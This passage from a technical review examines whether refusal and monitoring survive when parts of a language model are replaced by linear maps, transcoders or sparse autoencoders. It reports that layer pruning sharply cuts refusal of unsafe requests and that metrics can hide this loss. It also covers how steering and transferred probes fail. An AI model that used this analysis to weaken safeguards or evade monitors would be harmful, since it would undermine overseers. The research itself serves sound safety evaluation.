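Perplexity and accuracy can also favor different choices. When Yun and colleagues deleted the seven layers whose removal raised perplexity least and added no map, perplexity was 18.6, lower than in any row of the table. But accuracy was only 49.7%, about ten points below Ghosted Layers. If perplexity predicts accuracy on ordinary questions so poorly, there is little reason to trust it to predict refusal.

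### A chat model with a least-squares bridge

One of the main models Shopkhoev and colleagues tested was instruction-tuned (Llama 3 8B Instruct), unlike those in the studies of single feed-forward blocks. When they deleted 8 of its 32 layers, perplexity on LAMBADA rose from 3.1 to 2,217 with no map, but only to 20.2 with the least-squares T. Another version of T, trained to match the direction but not the length of the missing update, reduced perplexity to 15.9. Average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks was 0.70 for the original model, 0.58 after deletion with no map, and 0.63 with either map.

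Accuracy depended on the text used to fit the map. A least-squares map fitted on ordinary web pages kept 80% of the original accuracy, while one fitted on instructions and answers kept 90%. On science exam questions, the original model scored 0.93, compared with 0.86 for the bridged model when its map was fitted on general instructions and 0.89 when it was fitted on training questions of the same kind.

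These results suggest that including harmful requests and the original model's refusals in the data used to fit the map could be an easy way to protect refusal. Nobody appears to have tried this. Even then, a linear map could not fully reproduce a conjunction like the one in the earlier example.

Multiple-choice accuracy is also an unreliable substitute for a refusal test. Many multiple-choice benchmarks are scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to a few preset answers, whereas a refusal has to be generated. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) finds that pruned models can do well on tasks that don't require generating text but frequently fail on tasks that do.

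### Refusal after deletion

Dhoka and colleagues generated text with four small instruction-tuned models, one each from the OLMo 2, SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They deleted the layers with the lowest Block Influence from each model, choosing the number of layers separately so that the model's abilities would be damaged but still measurable. When they deleted four of Llama's 16 layers, for example, five of the six abilities they tracked fell to the level of guessing, so they deleted only two.

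The six abilities were producing valid structured data, calling software functions, following formatting instructions, solving grade-school math problems, refusing unsafe requests and answering knowledge questions. The refusal test used 100 unsafe and 100 benign prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution. The benign prompts often use alarming words in harmless ways, as in a question about how to kill a computer process, so a model can't separate the two groups by vocabulary alone.

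All four models refused unsafe prompts less often after pruning. The originals refused 66% to 97% of them, and the pruned models refused 29% to 51%. This directly measures a safety behavior after a linear substitution, though the substitute is only the identity map.

Dhoka and colleagues also combined the two refusal rates into a balanced score, the average of the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of benign prompts answered. By this measure the damage looks mild at first. Qwen's balanced score was 0.73 before pruning, and the pruned model retained 0.80 of it. However, a model that refuses everything, refuses nothing or refuses at random scores 0.5, so retention should be measured from that floor:

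pruned score = 0.80 × 0.73 = 0.584

corrected retention = (0.584 − 0.5) / (0.73 − 0.5) = 0.084 / 0.23 ≈ 0.37

The corrected figure can be read in terms of refusal rates, because the difference between the rates on unsafe and benign prompts is twice the balanced score's distance from 0.5. The original Qwen refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of benign ones, a difference of 46 percentage points. After pruning, the difference was about 17 points, or 37% of the original.

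| Model | Layers deleted | Refusal retained, raw | Refusal retained, corrected | Math retained | Function calling retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12, 13 (of 16) | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13–16, 24–26 (of 28) | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6, 20–22 (of 24) | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 8, 13 (of 16) | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

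The multiple-choice results need the same correction for guessing. Guessing would score 0.375 on average across the six benchmarks that Shopkhoev and colleagues used for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their better map retained 91% of the raw accuracy, but only about 80% of the accuracy above guessing.

The deletions badly damaged refusal, but the damage wasn't specific to refusal. Math and function calling almost disappeared in every model. Dhoka and colleagues ranked the six abilities by corrected damage and averaged the ranks over the four models. Instruction following was the least damaged on average, and refusal was the second least.

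Part of this difference comes from the scoring. A math answer counts only if the final number is exactly right, and a function call must have the right name and arguments. A response counts as a refusal if its first 300 characters contain any of 27 phrases, a standard that is much easier for a damaged model to meet. Most people concerned about safety will care more about how the refusal rate changes after pruning. A model that goes from refusing 97% of unsafe requests to refusing about half or fewer is much less safe, even if it has also lost the ability to do arithmetic.

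It is less clear how dangerous the unrefused responses were, because Dhoka and colleagues didn't check them for harmful content. Their scoring has no category for broken output, so gibberish counts as compliance. Many of the pruned models' responses may have been gibberish, since the pruned Llama produced readable structured data for only 10% of the prompts that asked for it. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates failures from refusals and compliance, and attributes a drop in compliance after heavy weight pruning to a large increase in failures. The same breakdown here would show how many of the lost refusals became usable harmful answers.

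The phrase matching seems reasonably accurate. One researcher labeled 240 responses without knowing which model had written them, and the automatic scores agreed with 92% of the labels. The scoring missed some indirect refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably slightly higher. An earlier version missed every refusal with a curly apostrophe, which Llama-3.2 uses, and the researchers rescored the results after finding the error. With only 100 prompts of each kind, differences of less than about ten points mean little. The fall in refusal is too large for scoring errors or the small sample to explain.

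It is harder to know whether larger models would lose as much. In experiments by Shopkhoev and colleagues, deleting a quarter of the model and adding a linear map left 88% of the raw benchmark accuracy in a 1B model, 92% in an 8B model and 97% in a 70B model. If refusal follows the same pattern, the results for these four small models overstate the risk for large ones. Some evidence from a different architecture suggests that refusal needs depth. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports that models that run the same layers several times lose refusal behaviour when they run fewer loops, with no linear map involved.

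### What healing restores

Dhoka and colleagues then healed the pruned models by training them on responses from the original models. The training data came from six pools, one for each ability except knowledge, plus a general pool. The safety pool mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions. In the simplest version, which they call uniform healing, each pool supplied an equal share of one million tokens.

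The balanced refusal score returned to between 0.96 and 1.04 of its original value in all four models. Math recovered far less, to between 0.15 and 0.38. But the balanced score doesn't reflect large differences in behavior, which are clearest in Qwen. Besides uniform healing, the researchers tried giving more data to the most damaged abilities and using a planner that chose the mixture after 21 short training runs. For Qwen, the planner allocated no data to the safety pool.

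| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Balanced score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% | 1.00 |
| Uniform healing, 1M tokens | about 99% | 59% | 0.96 |
| Uniform healing, 4.48M tokens | about 98% | 52% | 1.00 |
| More data for damaged abilities | about 68% | 9% | 1.09 |
| Planner, no safety data | 50% | 6% | 0.99 |

The approximate rates are calculated from the balanced score and the refusal rate on benign prompts. The last model refuses only half of the unsafe prompts, but its balanced score matches the original's because it refuses very few benign ones. The model from the longer uniform run behaves almost exactly like the original, and it also refuses half of the benign prompts.

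Healing with safety data seems to work largely by training the pruned model to imitate the original's refusals. A recovered refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that the computation behind those refusals survived pruning. The remaining layers may have kept the information, so that healing only had to reconnect it, or the model may have relearned refusal from the examples. Testing the pruned model with a probe for harmful requests before healing would help show which happened.

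The planner's result is also a reason for caution about healing on general text. Shopkhoev and colleagues healed a pruned Llama 2 7B on web pages. Training only the linear map lowered perplexity from 22.4 to 5.4, and training the whole model lowered it to 4.9, compared with 3.4 for the original. Both are good results for prediction, and training only the map keeps the bridge linear. But web pages contain few refusals, and if other models behave like Qwen, a model healed this way could regain most of its fluency but not its original refusal rate on unsafe requests.

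### The missing refusal rate

Dhoka and colleagues also tested LinearPatch on all four pruned models. This is the only known experiment that combines instruction-tuned models, a linear bridge and a refusal benchmark. They report that the patch partly restored function calling and structured output, but its capped mean retention was 0.13 to 0.28 lower than that of uniform healing. This measure averages retention over the six abilities and counts any value above 1 as 1.

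The patch helped overall. Averaged the same way, the published figures put the unpatched pruned models 0.28 to 0.48 behind uniform healing. For Llama, the patch must have closed at least about 0.2 of the gap.

Little of that improvement can have come from refusal. The pruned Llama had kept 0.75 of its raw refusal score, so restoring refusal completely would have raised the capped mean over six abilities by only 0.25 / 6 ≈ 0.04. If the patched Llama refused at random, it would still keep 0.5 / 0.83 ≈ 0.60 of the raw score, and the mean would fall by less than 0.03. The capped mean would therefore change little whether the patch fully repaired refusal or reduced it to chance.

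The paper gives no separate refusal rate for the patched models, but its public release includes predictions for individual prompts, so readers could calculate refusal rates on unsafe and benign prompts. No other published study seems to have measured refusal in a model with a linear bridge. Yun and colleagues note that their method does not directly address safety, and Chen and colleagues warn that layer pruning may harm some tasks much more than others.

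We also couldn't infer from LinearPatch's refusal rate how well a full least-squares map would restore refusal. LinearPatch mostly corrects the size of the activations, so it could fail to restore refusal even if the deleted layers' contribution to refusal were perfectly linear. A better test would be to run Ghosted Layers on the same four models, fitting some maps on web text and others on a mixture that includes harmful requests. The method needs no training, and Dhoka and colleagues did most of their Llama and Qwen runs on laptop graphics cards.

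## Linearized models of a single prompt and the error they leave out

The surrogates in the previous sections apply one matrix to every prompt, and all make errors. These errors almost disappear if the matrix can change from prompt to prompt. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, represents an entire language model as a set of matrices that reproduce its output on one prompt to about one part in a million.

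Interpretability researchers use a related construction to build attribution graphs, which trace how a model produced a particular output. These graphs can also match the original model almost perfectly, but only with a correction term that contains the simplified model's errors. Most studies in this area measured next-token predictions or general abilities, so they provide only indirect evidence about safety behaviors.

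### Freezing the nonlinear parts

Golden's method relies on the fact that the nonlinear operations in many recent models have the form of a linear function multiplied by a factor that depends on the input. The Swish activation function, for example, is x · σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1. Golden runs the model on a prompt x*, records these factors and treats them as constants:

normalization: x / s(x) becomes x / s(x*)

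gated feed-forward block: Swish(Wx) ⊗ Zx becomes Swish(Wx*) ⊗ Zx

attention: A(x) Vx becomes A(x*) Vx

Here s(x) is the scale of the vector, ⊗ multiplies two vectors number by number, and A(x) holds the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. After freezing, only matrix multiplications and additions are left. They combine into one matrix Jᵢ for each input token, and the model's final vector is

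y* = J₀(x*) x₀* + J₁(x*) x₁* + … + Jₖ(x*) xₖ*

Golden applied the method to models with up to 70 billion parameters from six families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. He divided the standard deviation of the error by that of the output and found a ratio of about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ with 16-bit arithmetic. This difference suggests that most of the remaining error is rounding.

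### Why an exact map doesn't make the model linear

Matching a function at a single input is easy. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix

y xᵀ / ‖x‖²

maps x to y exactly, no matter how complicated the process that produced y. Golden's matrices are more informative than this one because he builds them from the model's own weights. But a tiny error at one input is not evidence that the model is close to linear.

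Freezing a ReLU moves the nonlinearity into the choice of linear map, as the conjunction from the first section shows. The unit ReLU(2h + 2c − 3) outputs 1 when a request names a dangerous substance (h = 1) and asks for instructions (c = 1), and 0 otherwise. On a request with both features, the ReLU is on and the frozen unit is 2h + 2c − 3, which correctly gives 1. On any other request, the ReLU is off and the frozen unit is 0, which is also correct. Each map is wrong for the other kind of request, since the first gives −1 when only one feature is present and the second gives 0 when both are. Choosing between the maps requires checking for the conjunction, which the original model does before the unit is frozen.

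A linear surrogate has to use the same W and b for both kinds of request, so its best output for the conjunction was 0.19. Golden's method instead calculates new matrices for every prompt, which requires running the full nonlinear model first. He also notes that the matrices change greatly even for inputs close to the original.

The frozen map can also mispredict the effect of small changes. At x = 1, σ(x) is about 0.73, so the frozen Swish function is 0.73x. If x rises to 1.1, the real function rises by 0.094 and the frozen one by 0.073. An ordinary derivative would predict a rise of 0.093, because it accounts for the change in σ(x). The frozen map could therefore mispredict the effect of a steering vector even when it reproduces the unsteered output exactly.

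In a pilot experiment, Golden calculated the matrices for the phrase "The Golden Gate" up to a middle layer, froze them, applied them to a different prompt, and blended the result with that prompt's own activations. Llama 3.1 8B then completed a sentence about visiting Arizona by mentioning a Golden Gate Bridge trail in the Grand Canyon. He gives only one example for each of three chat models, but they fit the idea that the matrices calculated for a prompt carry much of its meaning.

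Golden suggests that auditors could examine the matrices for bias, misinformation or toxic content. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest directions in the later layers correspond to words such as "bridge" and "highway". He didn't measure refusal or test whether the method finds harmful content.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph breaks the calculation for one prompt into smaller steps. To make the steps readable, researchers put a transcoder in place of each feed-forward block. A transcoder is a network trained to predict the block's output from its input using only a few active features:

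z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

T(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z usually has many more entries than x, but most of them are zero on any given input. Ideally, each entry responds to one recognizable concept. The function f determines which entries are nonzero, so the transcoder as a whole is nonlinear. It is a sparse surrogate for the block and is much more flexible than Wx + b.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses such graphs to study whether models plan ahead. When Qwen-3 14B reads "Someone who handles financial records is", it predicts "an". The graph contains features for "accountant" that strengthen other features promoting "an", so the model seems to select the noun before it outputs the article. Setting such planning features to zero made "an" less likely in examples that needed it, which is evidence that the features affect the output.

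Each edge of the graph gives the direct effect of one feature on another. To calculate these effects, Hanna and Ameisen freeze the attention weights and normalization factors at their values for the prompt, much as Golden does. The effects are exact as long as those values stay fixed.

This condition matters for safety. If a model refuses because attention carried information from a dangerous word to the end of the prompt, the graph can show what happened to that information but not why attention selected that word. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of graph and acknowledges this limit. Its reports of no detectable signal for a task apply only to the feed-forward pathway it traced.

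### What error nodes add

Transcoders make mistakes, and an attribution graph corrects them with error nodes. For each block, the researcher runs the original model on the prompt x* and records the difference

e = g(x*) − T(x*)

where g is the original block. The local replacement model then uses T(x*) + e, which equals g(x*). With every block corrected in this way, the replacement model gives the same output as the original, apart from rounding. The match would be just as good if the transcoders were random, because the error nodes would then contain almost everything. A transcoder's quality shows only when the error nodes are removed.

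An error node has edges leading out of it but none leading in, because nothing in the graph explains how the block produced that part of its output. Suppose a transcoder fails to detect when a prompt both mentions a dangerous substance and asks for instructions. On such a prompt, the original unit outputs 1, the transcoder outputs 0, and the error node supplies the missing 1. The graph correctly shows a refusal but attributes it to an unexplained constant.

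Interventions could then mislead an auditor. If the auditor removes the "dangerous substance" feature, the real unit drops to 0 and the model stops refusing. In the graph, the error node keeps its recorded value of 1, so the replacement model still refuses. This example is invented, but the same thing can happen whenever editing a feature would change the true error.

### Fidelity without error nodes

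Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) report the clearest test on a safety-trained model in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. They trained a transcoder for each feed-forward block of Llama-2-7B-chat and compared the replacement model with the original on ten samples. They measured the difference between the models' next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical.

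The mean divergence was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 (standard deviation 18.32) without them. Wagle and colleagues describe this as a 99.997% improvement and conclude that error nodes are necessary. The result without error nodes is more informative, because divergence is almost guaranteed to be low when they are included.

A divergence of 47 is very large. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would diverge from the original by at most ln 32,000 ≈ 10.4, if calculated in the usual direction. The uncorrected replacement model must therefore assign very low probabilities to tokens that the original model rates as likely. For comparison, when Yun and colleagues deleted seven layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B without a bridge, its average loss rose by about 5.6 on the same logarithmic scale.

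This bad result may have several causes. The transcoders had only 4,096 features each, whereas a feed-forward block in this model has 11,008 hidden units. Replacing all the blocks at once also lets errors build up from layer to layer, as they did with linear surrogates. Error nodes prevent this by correcting each block before the next one runs. Wagle and colleagues also relied on the error correction to account for attention and other parts of the model that the transcoders don't cover, so removing it may have removed more than the corrections for the transcoders' mistakes.

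Mao and colleagues report much better fidelity for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using transcoders with 163,840 features per block. They tested each model on 150 prompts about managing an assistant's memory, for example by choosing whether to add, update, delete or keep a stored fact. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 97.3% to 98.7% of the prompts, so the two disagreed on two to four prompts per model.

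| Study | Model | Features per block | Error term | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagle and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 4,096 | included | 0.0014 |
| Wagle and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 4,096 | removed | 46.96 |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen-3, four sizes | 163,840 | not specified | 0.0004 to 0.0026 |

The results may not be directly comparable, because Mao and colleagues build their graphs with an error term for each block but don't specify whether the fidelity test kept it. Their divergences are close to the value that Wagle and colleagues obtained with error nodes, which is some reason to suspect that the test kept the term. If the test left it out, the result would be impressive, but only for a narrow task. Each prompt ends partway through a structured answer, which limits the plausible next tokens, and Mao and colleagues measured divergence over only the 100 most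 likely tokens at that one position.

Neither study measured how often the uncorrected replacement model refuses harmful requests. At a divergence of 47, the model would be very unlikely to produce a coherent refusal. The divergence of 0.002 was measured on memory tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether the model would still refuse.

### How these errors differ from ρ(x)

It would be easy to mistake the error of a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the nonlinear residual ρ(x). They are different quantities:

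| Quantity | Definition | Can a linear map of the input predict part of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear residual ρ(x) | block's output minus its best affine fit | no, on the data used for the fit |
| Transcoder error | block's output minus the transcoder's output | yes, possibly a large part |
| SAE error | activation minus the SAE's reconstruction of it | yes, often about half |

A transcoder can capture some behavior that a linear map can't. For example, a single feature that detects both a dangerous substance and a request for instructions could reproduce the conjunction exactly. But if a block only rotated its input, a matrix would reproduce it perfectly, while a transcoder limited to a few dozen active features might not, so a large transcoder error isn't evidence that a block is strongly nonlinear.

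An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input activation, whereas a transcoder imitates a block. A linear map can reconstruct the activation perfectly by copying it, so ρ(x) for this task would be zero. All of the SAE's error comes from having to describe the activation with a small number of features.

### The linear and nonlinear parts of SAE error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text and fitted a linear map L, with an offset omitted here for simplicity, from each activation x to the SAE's error on it. This divides the error into two parts:

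x − SAE(x) = Lx + n(x)

Lx is the part of the error that the linear map predicts, and n(x) is the remainder, called nonlinear error. On activations held out from the fit, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and typically about half.

The name "nonlinear error" could suggest that n(x) comes from nonlinear computation in the language model. Rearranging the equation shows that this isn't necessarily so:

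SAE(x) = (I − L)x − n(x)

n(x) is uncorrelated with x on the fitting data, so (I − L)x is the best linear fit to the SAE's output. Apart from its sign, n(x) is therefore the nonlinear residual of the SAE, not of any part of the language model. It could still reflect something about how the model arranges its activations, because that arrangement affects where the SAE fails.

Making the SAE larger mainly reduced the linear part of the error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the total number of features grew, with the number of active features held fixed. Engels and colleagues also tried a slower, more careful way of choosing the active features, which reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part.

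They suspected that the linear part contains features that a larger SAE would learn, and that the nonlinear part contains fewer of them. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences support the hypothesis but are small.

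To measure how much each part matters to the model, Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of its error. Each part restored lost predictive performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have contributed slightly more than expected. On average, the nonlinear part affects text prediction but isn't especially important for it, though a refusal could still depend on that part.

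An error's effect depends on its direction as well as its size. Engels and colleagues describe earlier work by Wes Gurnee, who found that SAE errors increase loss more than random errors of the same size. Two later studies found that random errors increase loss as much as SAE errors do if they point along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors may therefore increase loss more because they resemble real changes in the model's state, which later layers respond to more strongly than to arbitrary noise.

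### Better reconstruction without better predictions

Recent work on transcoders suggests that the size of an error can be a bad guide to its effect. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with a simpler replacement that keeps only the most active neurons in each feed-forward block. On Gemma 3 4B, this replacement initially did badly on both reconstruction and prediction. After they trained a linear map to correct its output, it had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, even though it reconstructed the blocks' output much less accurately.

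They then added a learned connection from each block's input directly to its output, along with other small corrections. Reconstruction improved, but KL divergence didn't. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behavior. However, they trained the corrected neurons partly to reduce KL divergence, which may explain some of the neurons' advantage over the transcoders.

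This fits the earlier results for linear surrogates, where R² poorly predicted the rise in perplexity. Neither this study nor the one by Engels and colleagues shows which parts of the output matter for refusal, because both measured KL divergence or loss on general text.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the transcoder's derivatives with the original block's. These derivatives describe how the output responds to small changes in the input. Most of the agreement comes from some transcoder features that each closely match a single neuron in the block, while the other features match poorly. This could matter more for steering than reconstruction error does, because a transcoder might reproduce a block's normal output well but respond differently when someone adds a steering vector upstream.

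### Inserting an SAE without steering

The simplest test of what an SAE leaves out is to replace an activation with its reconstruction, change nothing else and measure the model's behavior. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) did this with Phi-3 Mini, a small safety-trained model from Microsoft. The SAE was inserted after the sixth layer and had 24,576 features, 32 of them active at a time.

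| Phi-3 Mini | MMLU (general knowledge) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | GSM8K (school math) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.80% | 65.00% | 82.50% |
| SAE inserted, no steering | 66.46% | 66.25% | 85.67% |

O'Brien and colleagues consider performance largely unaffected. The fall on MMLU is probably real, since the benchmark has about 14,000 questions, but it is only about 5% of the model's accuracy above guessing. The rise in math is harder to explain and may be partly chance. O'Brien and colleagues don't say whether they left out the reconstruction error in this test. Adding it back would have restored the original activations and presumably the original scores, so the changed scores suggest they left it out.

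The test conditions also favored the SAE. They replaced activations at only one layer, which they chose because the SAE reconstructed it much better than the other layers they tried. About 14% of the SAE's training examples came from chats, toxic text, jailbreak attempts and the training half of a refusal benchmark. An SAE trained only on web pages might lose more of the features involved in refusal.

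The table has no column for refusal because O'Brien and colleagues measured refusal only in the original model and in steered models, where they held a refusal-related feature at a fixed value. At the highest setting in their main results, Phi-3 Mini refused 96% of unsafe prompts on the Wild Guard benchmark, up from 58%, but it also refused 68% of safe prompts, up from 6%. MMLU accuracy fell to 36%. Strong steering has such large effects that these results can't show what insertion alone does to refusal.

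Their weakest steering of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct comes closer. They tried two refusal features, each at a setting of 0.5:

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Unsafe refused, Wild Guard | Unsafe refused, XSTest | Safe refused, Wild Guard | Safe refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.8% | 96.0% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| First feature at 0.5 | 62.7% | 95.5% | 4.4% | 10.8% |
| Second feature at 0.5 | 63.9% | 95.5% | 3.9% | 8.4% |

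Refusal of unsafe prompts barely fell on one benchmark and rose slightly on the other. O'Brien and colleagues write that they combined the reconstruction error with the steered reconstruction before passing it to the next layer. If so, these runs tested only slight steering toward refusal in an otherwise intact model. The same results without the error would be the best sign so far that refusal can survive an SAE insertion, although the steering could have hidden a small loss.

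Few later tests seem to report refusal when an SAE is inserted without steering. *REINS* (2026), a study of refusal steering, compares its methods with the original model without an SAE. As a control, it sets randomly chosen SAE features to zero. This helps show whether the choice of features matters, but the control both inserts the SAE and removes features, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the SAE's reconstruction.

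Anyone who already has an SAE for a chat model could make the missing comparison with little extra work. They would measure refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts for the original model and for the model with the reconstruction inserted, without steering or the error term. Adding Lx back in a third run would show how much of any lost refusal a linear correction restores and how much depends on n(x).

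The part of an activation that an SAE does not reconstruct may matter for safety. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found that behavior suppressed through SAE features can return, mainly through that part.

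## Carrying probes and steering vectors between models by affine maps

Affine stitching fits a map from one model's activations to another's. This could let a safety team reuse a monitor after a model upgrade without labeling new examples.

In most stitching experiments the receiving model keeps all its layers, so the results are only indirect evidence about linear surrogates. One study steered refusal with a vector carried over from another model and measured how harmful the answers were, but it replaced no layers. Another mapped whole activations into a second model, which finished the computation, but it measured only text prediction.

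### Starting in one model and finishing in another

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, connected a small and a large model from the same family. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who developed LinearPatch.) They chose a layer in each model and fitted one map in each direction:

h_large ≈ U h_small + b_U

h_small ≈ D h_large + b_D

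They trained both maps together on web text, minimizing the sum of four average squared errors. Two measure how far each map's predictions are from the other model's activations. The other two measure how much an activation from either model changes when it is mapped to the other model and back, which pushes the maps to undo each other. They can't do so perfectly because the small model's activations have fewer dimensions (2,304 versus 3,584 in the Gemma 2 pair).

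To test the maps, Chen and colleagues ran the early layers of one model, mapped the activations into a second model, and ran that model's late layers. The table compares the stitched model's loss with the second model's own loss.

| Start → finish | Loss of finishing model alone | Loss when stitched | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 3.14 | 3.99 | 27% |
| Pythia 160M → 70M | 3.60 | 4.21 | 17% |
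| GPT-2 Small → Medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 11% |
| GPT-2 Medium → Small | 3.07 | 3.35 | 9.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B → 2B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 8.3% |

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so these percentages make the damage look smaller than it is. A rise from 2.36 to 3.28 multiplies perplexity by about 2.5, and a rise from 2.52 to 2.73 multiplies it by about 1.2.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the weaker model limits the stitched model's performance. This fits GPT-2, where starting in the small model and finishing in the medium one gives almost exactly the small model's own loss. It doesn't fully explain the Gemma results, where stitching in either direction gives a higher loss than running the 2B model alone. Stitching from 2B to 9B gives a loss of 3.28, and the reverse stitch does worse than the 2B model even though its early layers come from the stronger model.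 The 9B model's activations probably contain most of the information the 2B model needs, but an affine map doesn't put all of it in a form that the 2B model's late layers can use.

### Why probes and steering vectors need different maps

A steering vector is a change in an activation. If someone adds s to the small model's activation, the predicted activation in the large model changes by

U(h_small + s) + b_U − (U h_small + b_U) = U s

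The offset cancels, so the carried steering vector is U s.

A probe computes a score wᵀh_small. To use it on the large model, one first needs an estimate of h_small, which the downward map provides:

wᵀ(D h_large + b_D) = (Dᵀw)ᵀ h_large + wᵀb_D

The carried probe is therefore Dᵀw, where Dᵀ is the transpose of the reverse map. The last term adds the same constant to every score, so a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold has to allow for it.

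The same vector can map to very different vectors depending on whether it is used for steering or as a probe. Suppose, as an invented example, that the small model stores two numbers, x and y, and the large model stores 10x and y. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1) in the large model. A probe that computes x + y also has weights (1, 1) in the small model, but it needs weights (0.1, 1) in the large one to give the same score. The two mapped vectors are about 79 degrees apart. If an engineer mapped the probe as though it were a steering vector, it would compute 100x + y and almost ignore y.

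The two rules agree only when the map preserves lengths and angles, as a rotation does. The transpose of a rotation is its inverse, so D = Uᵀ and Dᵀw = Uw.

A sparse autoencoder needs both rules because its encoder reads features from the activation and its decoder writes them back. Chen and colleagues carried an autoencoder from Gemma 2 2B to 9B this way, and it left 42% of the variance unexplained in the new model, compared with 21% in the original. In the smaller Pythia pair, training that started from a carried autoencoder needed 30–50% less computation to reach high accuracy.

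### Transfer within a model family

Chen and colleagues tested probes carried between the two Pythia models on eight ordinary classification tasks. A probe trained on the 70M model and applied to mapped activations from the 160M model was about as accurate as one trained directly on the 160M model. Probes that used only a few sparse autoencoder features also transferred fairly well, except on tasks about code and human languages, where they needed retraining.

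For steering, they computed vectors that make a model answer in a particular language, and carried them between the two Gemma models. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B answered 163 English prompts in the target language, for some of the 20 languages.

| Target language | Steered with 9B's own vector | Steered with the vector carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
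| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

Averaged over all 20 languages, the 9B model's own vectors work 32% of the time and the carried ones 22%. These averages make transfer look better than it usually is, because in French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese the model's own vectors barely work and the carried ones do much better. Without these four languages, the averages are 37% and 13%.

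The French result is odd because the 9B model's French vector, when mapped to the 2B model, produces French answers 77% of the time. The vector must therefore contain a usable direction for French. Perhaps it also contains something that interferes with steering in the 9B model and that the map removes.

Transfer tends to work better for languages that are common in web text, which is used to fit the maps. A map fitted mostly on English may be inaccurate for Greek or Czech, much as a surrogate fitted on Wikipedia may be inaccurate for harmful requests.

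The same problem may explain a weaker result that matters more for safety. Chen and colleagues also stitched the instruction-tuned Gemma models and carried over vectors for following instructions, such as formatting rules. Transfer from the small model to the large one was generally weak, and no carried vector worked better than the receiving model's own. They computed these vectors at the last token of the prompt, just after the special tokens that mark conversation turns. Ordinary web text doesn't contain those tokens, so the maps were not fitted to them. Noise may also have contributed, since some of the vectors came from only about ten example pairs. Researchers often compute refusal directions at the same token position.

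### The transferability hypothesis and refusal

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose a general reason to expect transfer. They hypothesize that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map can approximately convert activations at some layer of one model into activations at some layer of the other. They treat each model's activations as a projection of a larger space of features that the models share. If both models activate the same features equally strongly, one could recover the features from the first model's activation and project them into the second model's space.

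The argument also requires that the features be recoverable from the first model's activation. They generally aren't when the first model has fewer dimensions than the shared space, so even in theory the map would usually be approximate.

Bello and colleagues present two kinds of evidence, and one of them is much weaker than it looks. They fitted a linear map between the feature vectors of two sparse autoencoders, one for each Gemma 2 model, and took the small error as strong support. But the error they report, 114, is about what unrelated vectors would give. Each autoencoder has 16,384 features. If every feature vector has length 1, as is usual, the error with no map at all would be √16,384 = 128. A regression with 3,584 predictors fits about 22% of 16,384 unrelated data points by chance, which leaves an error of

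128 × √0.78 ≈ 113

The random comparison gave much larger errors, possibly because its matrices had larger entries. The result isn't evidence against the hypothesis either. Two separately trained autoencoders have their features in different orders, so a test that matches features by position would probably fail even if the models were closely related.

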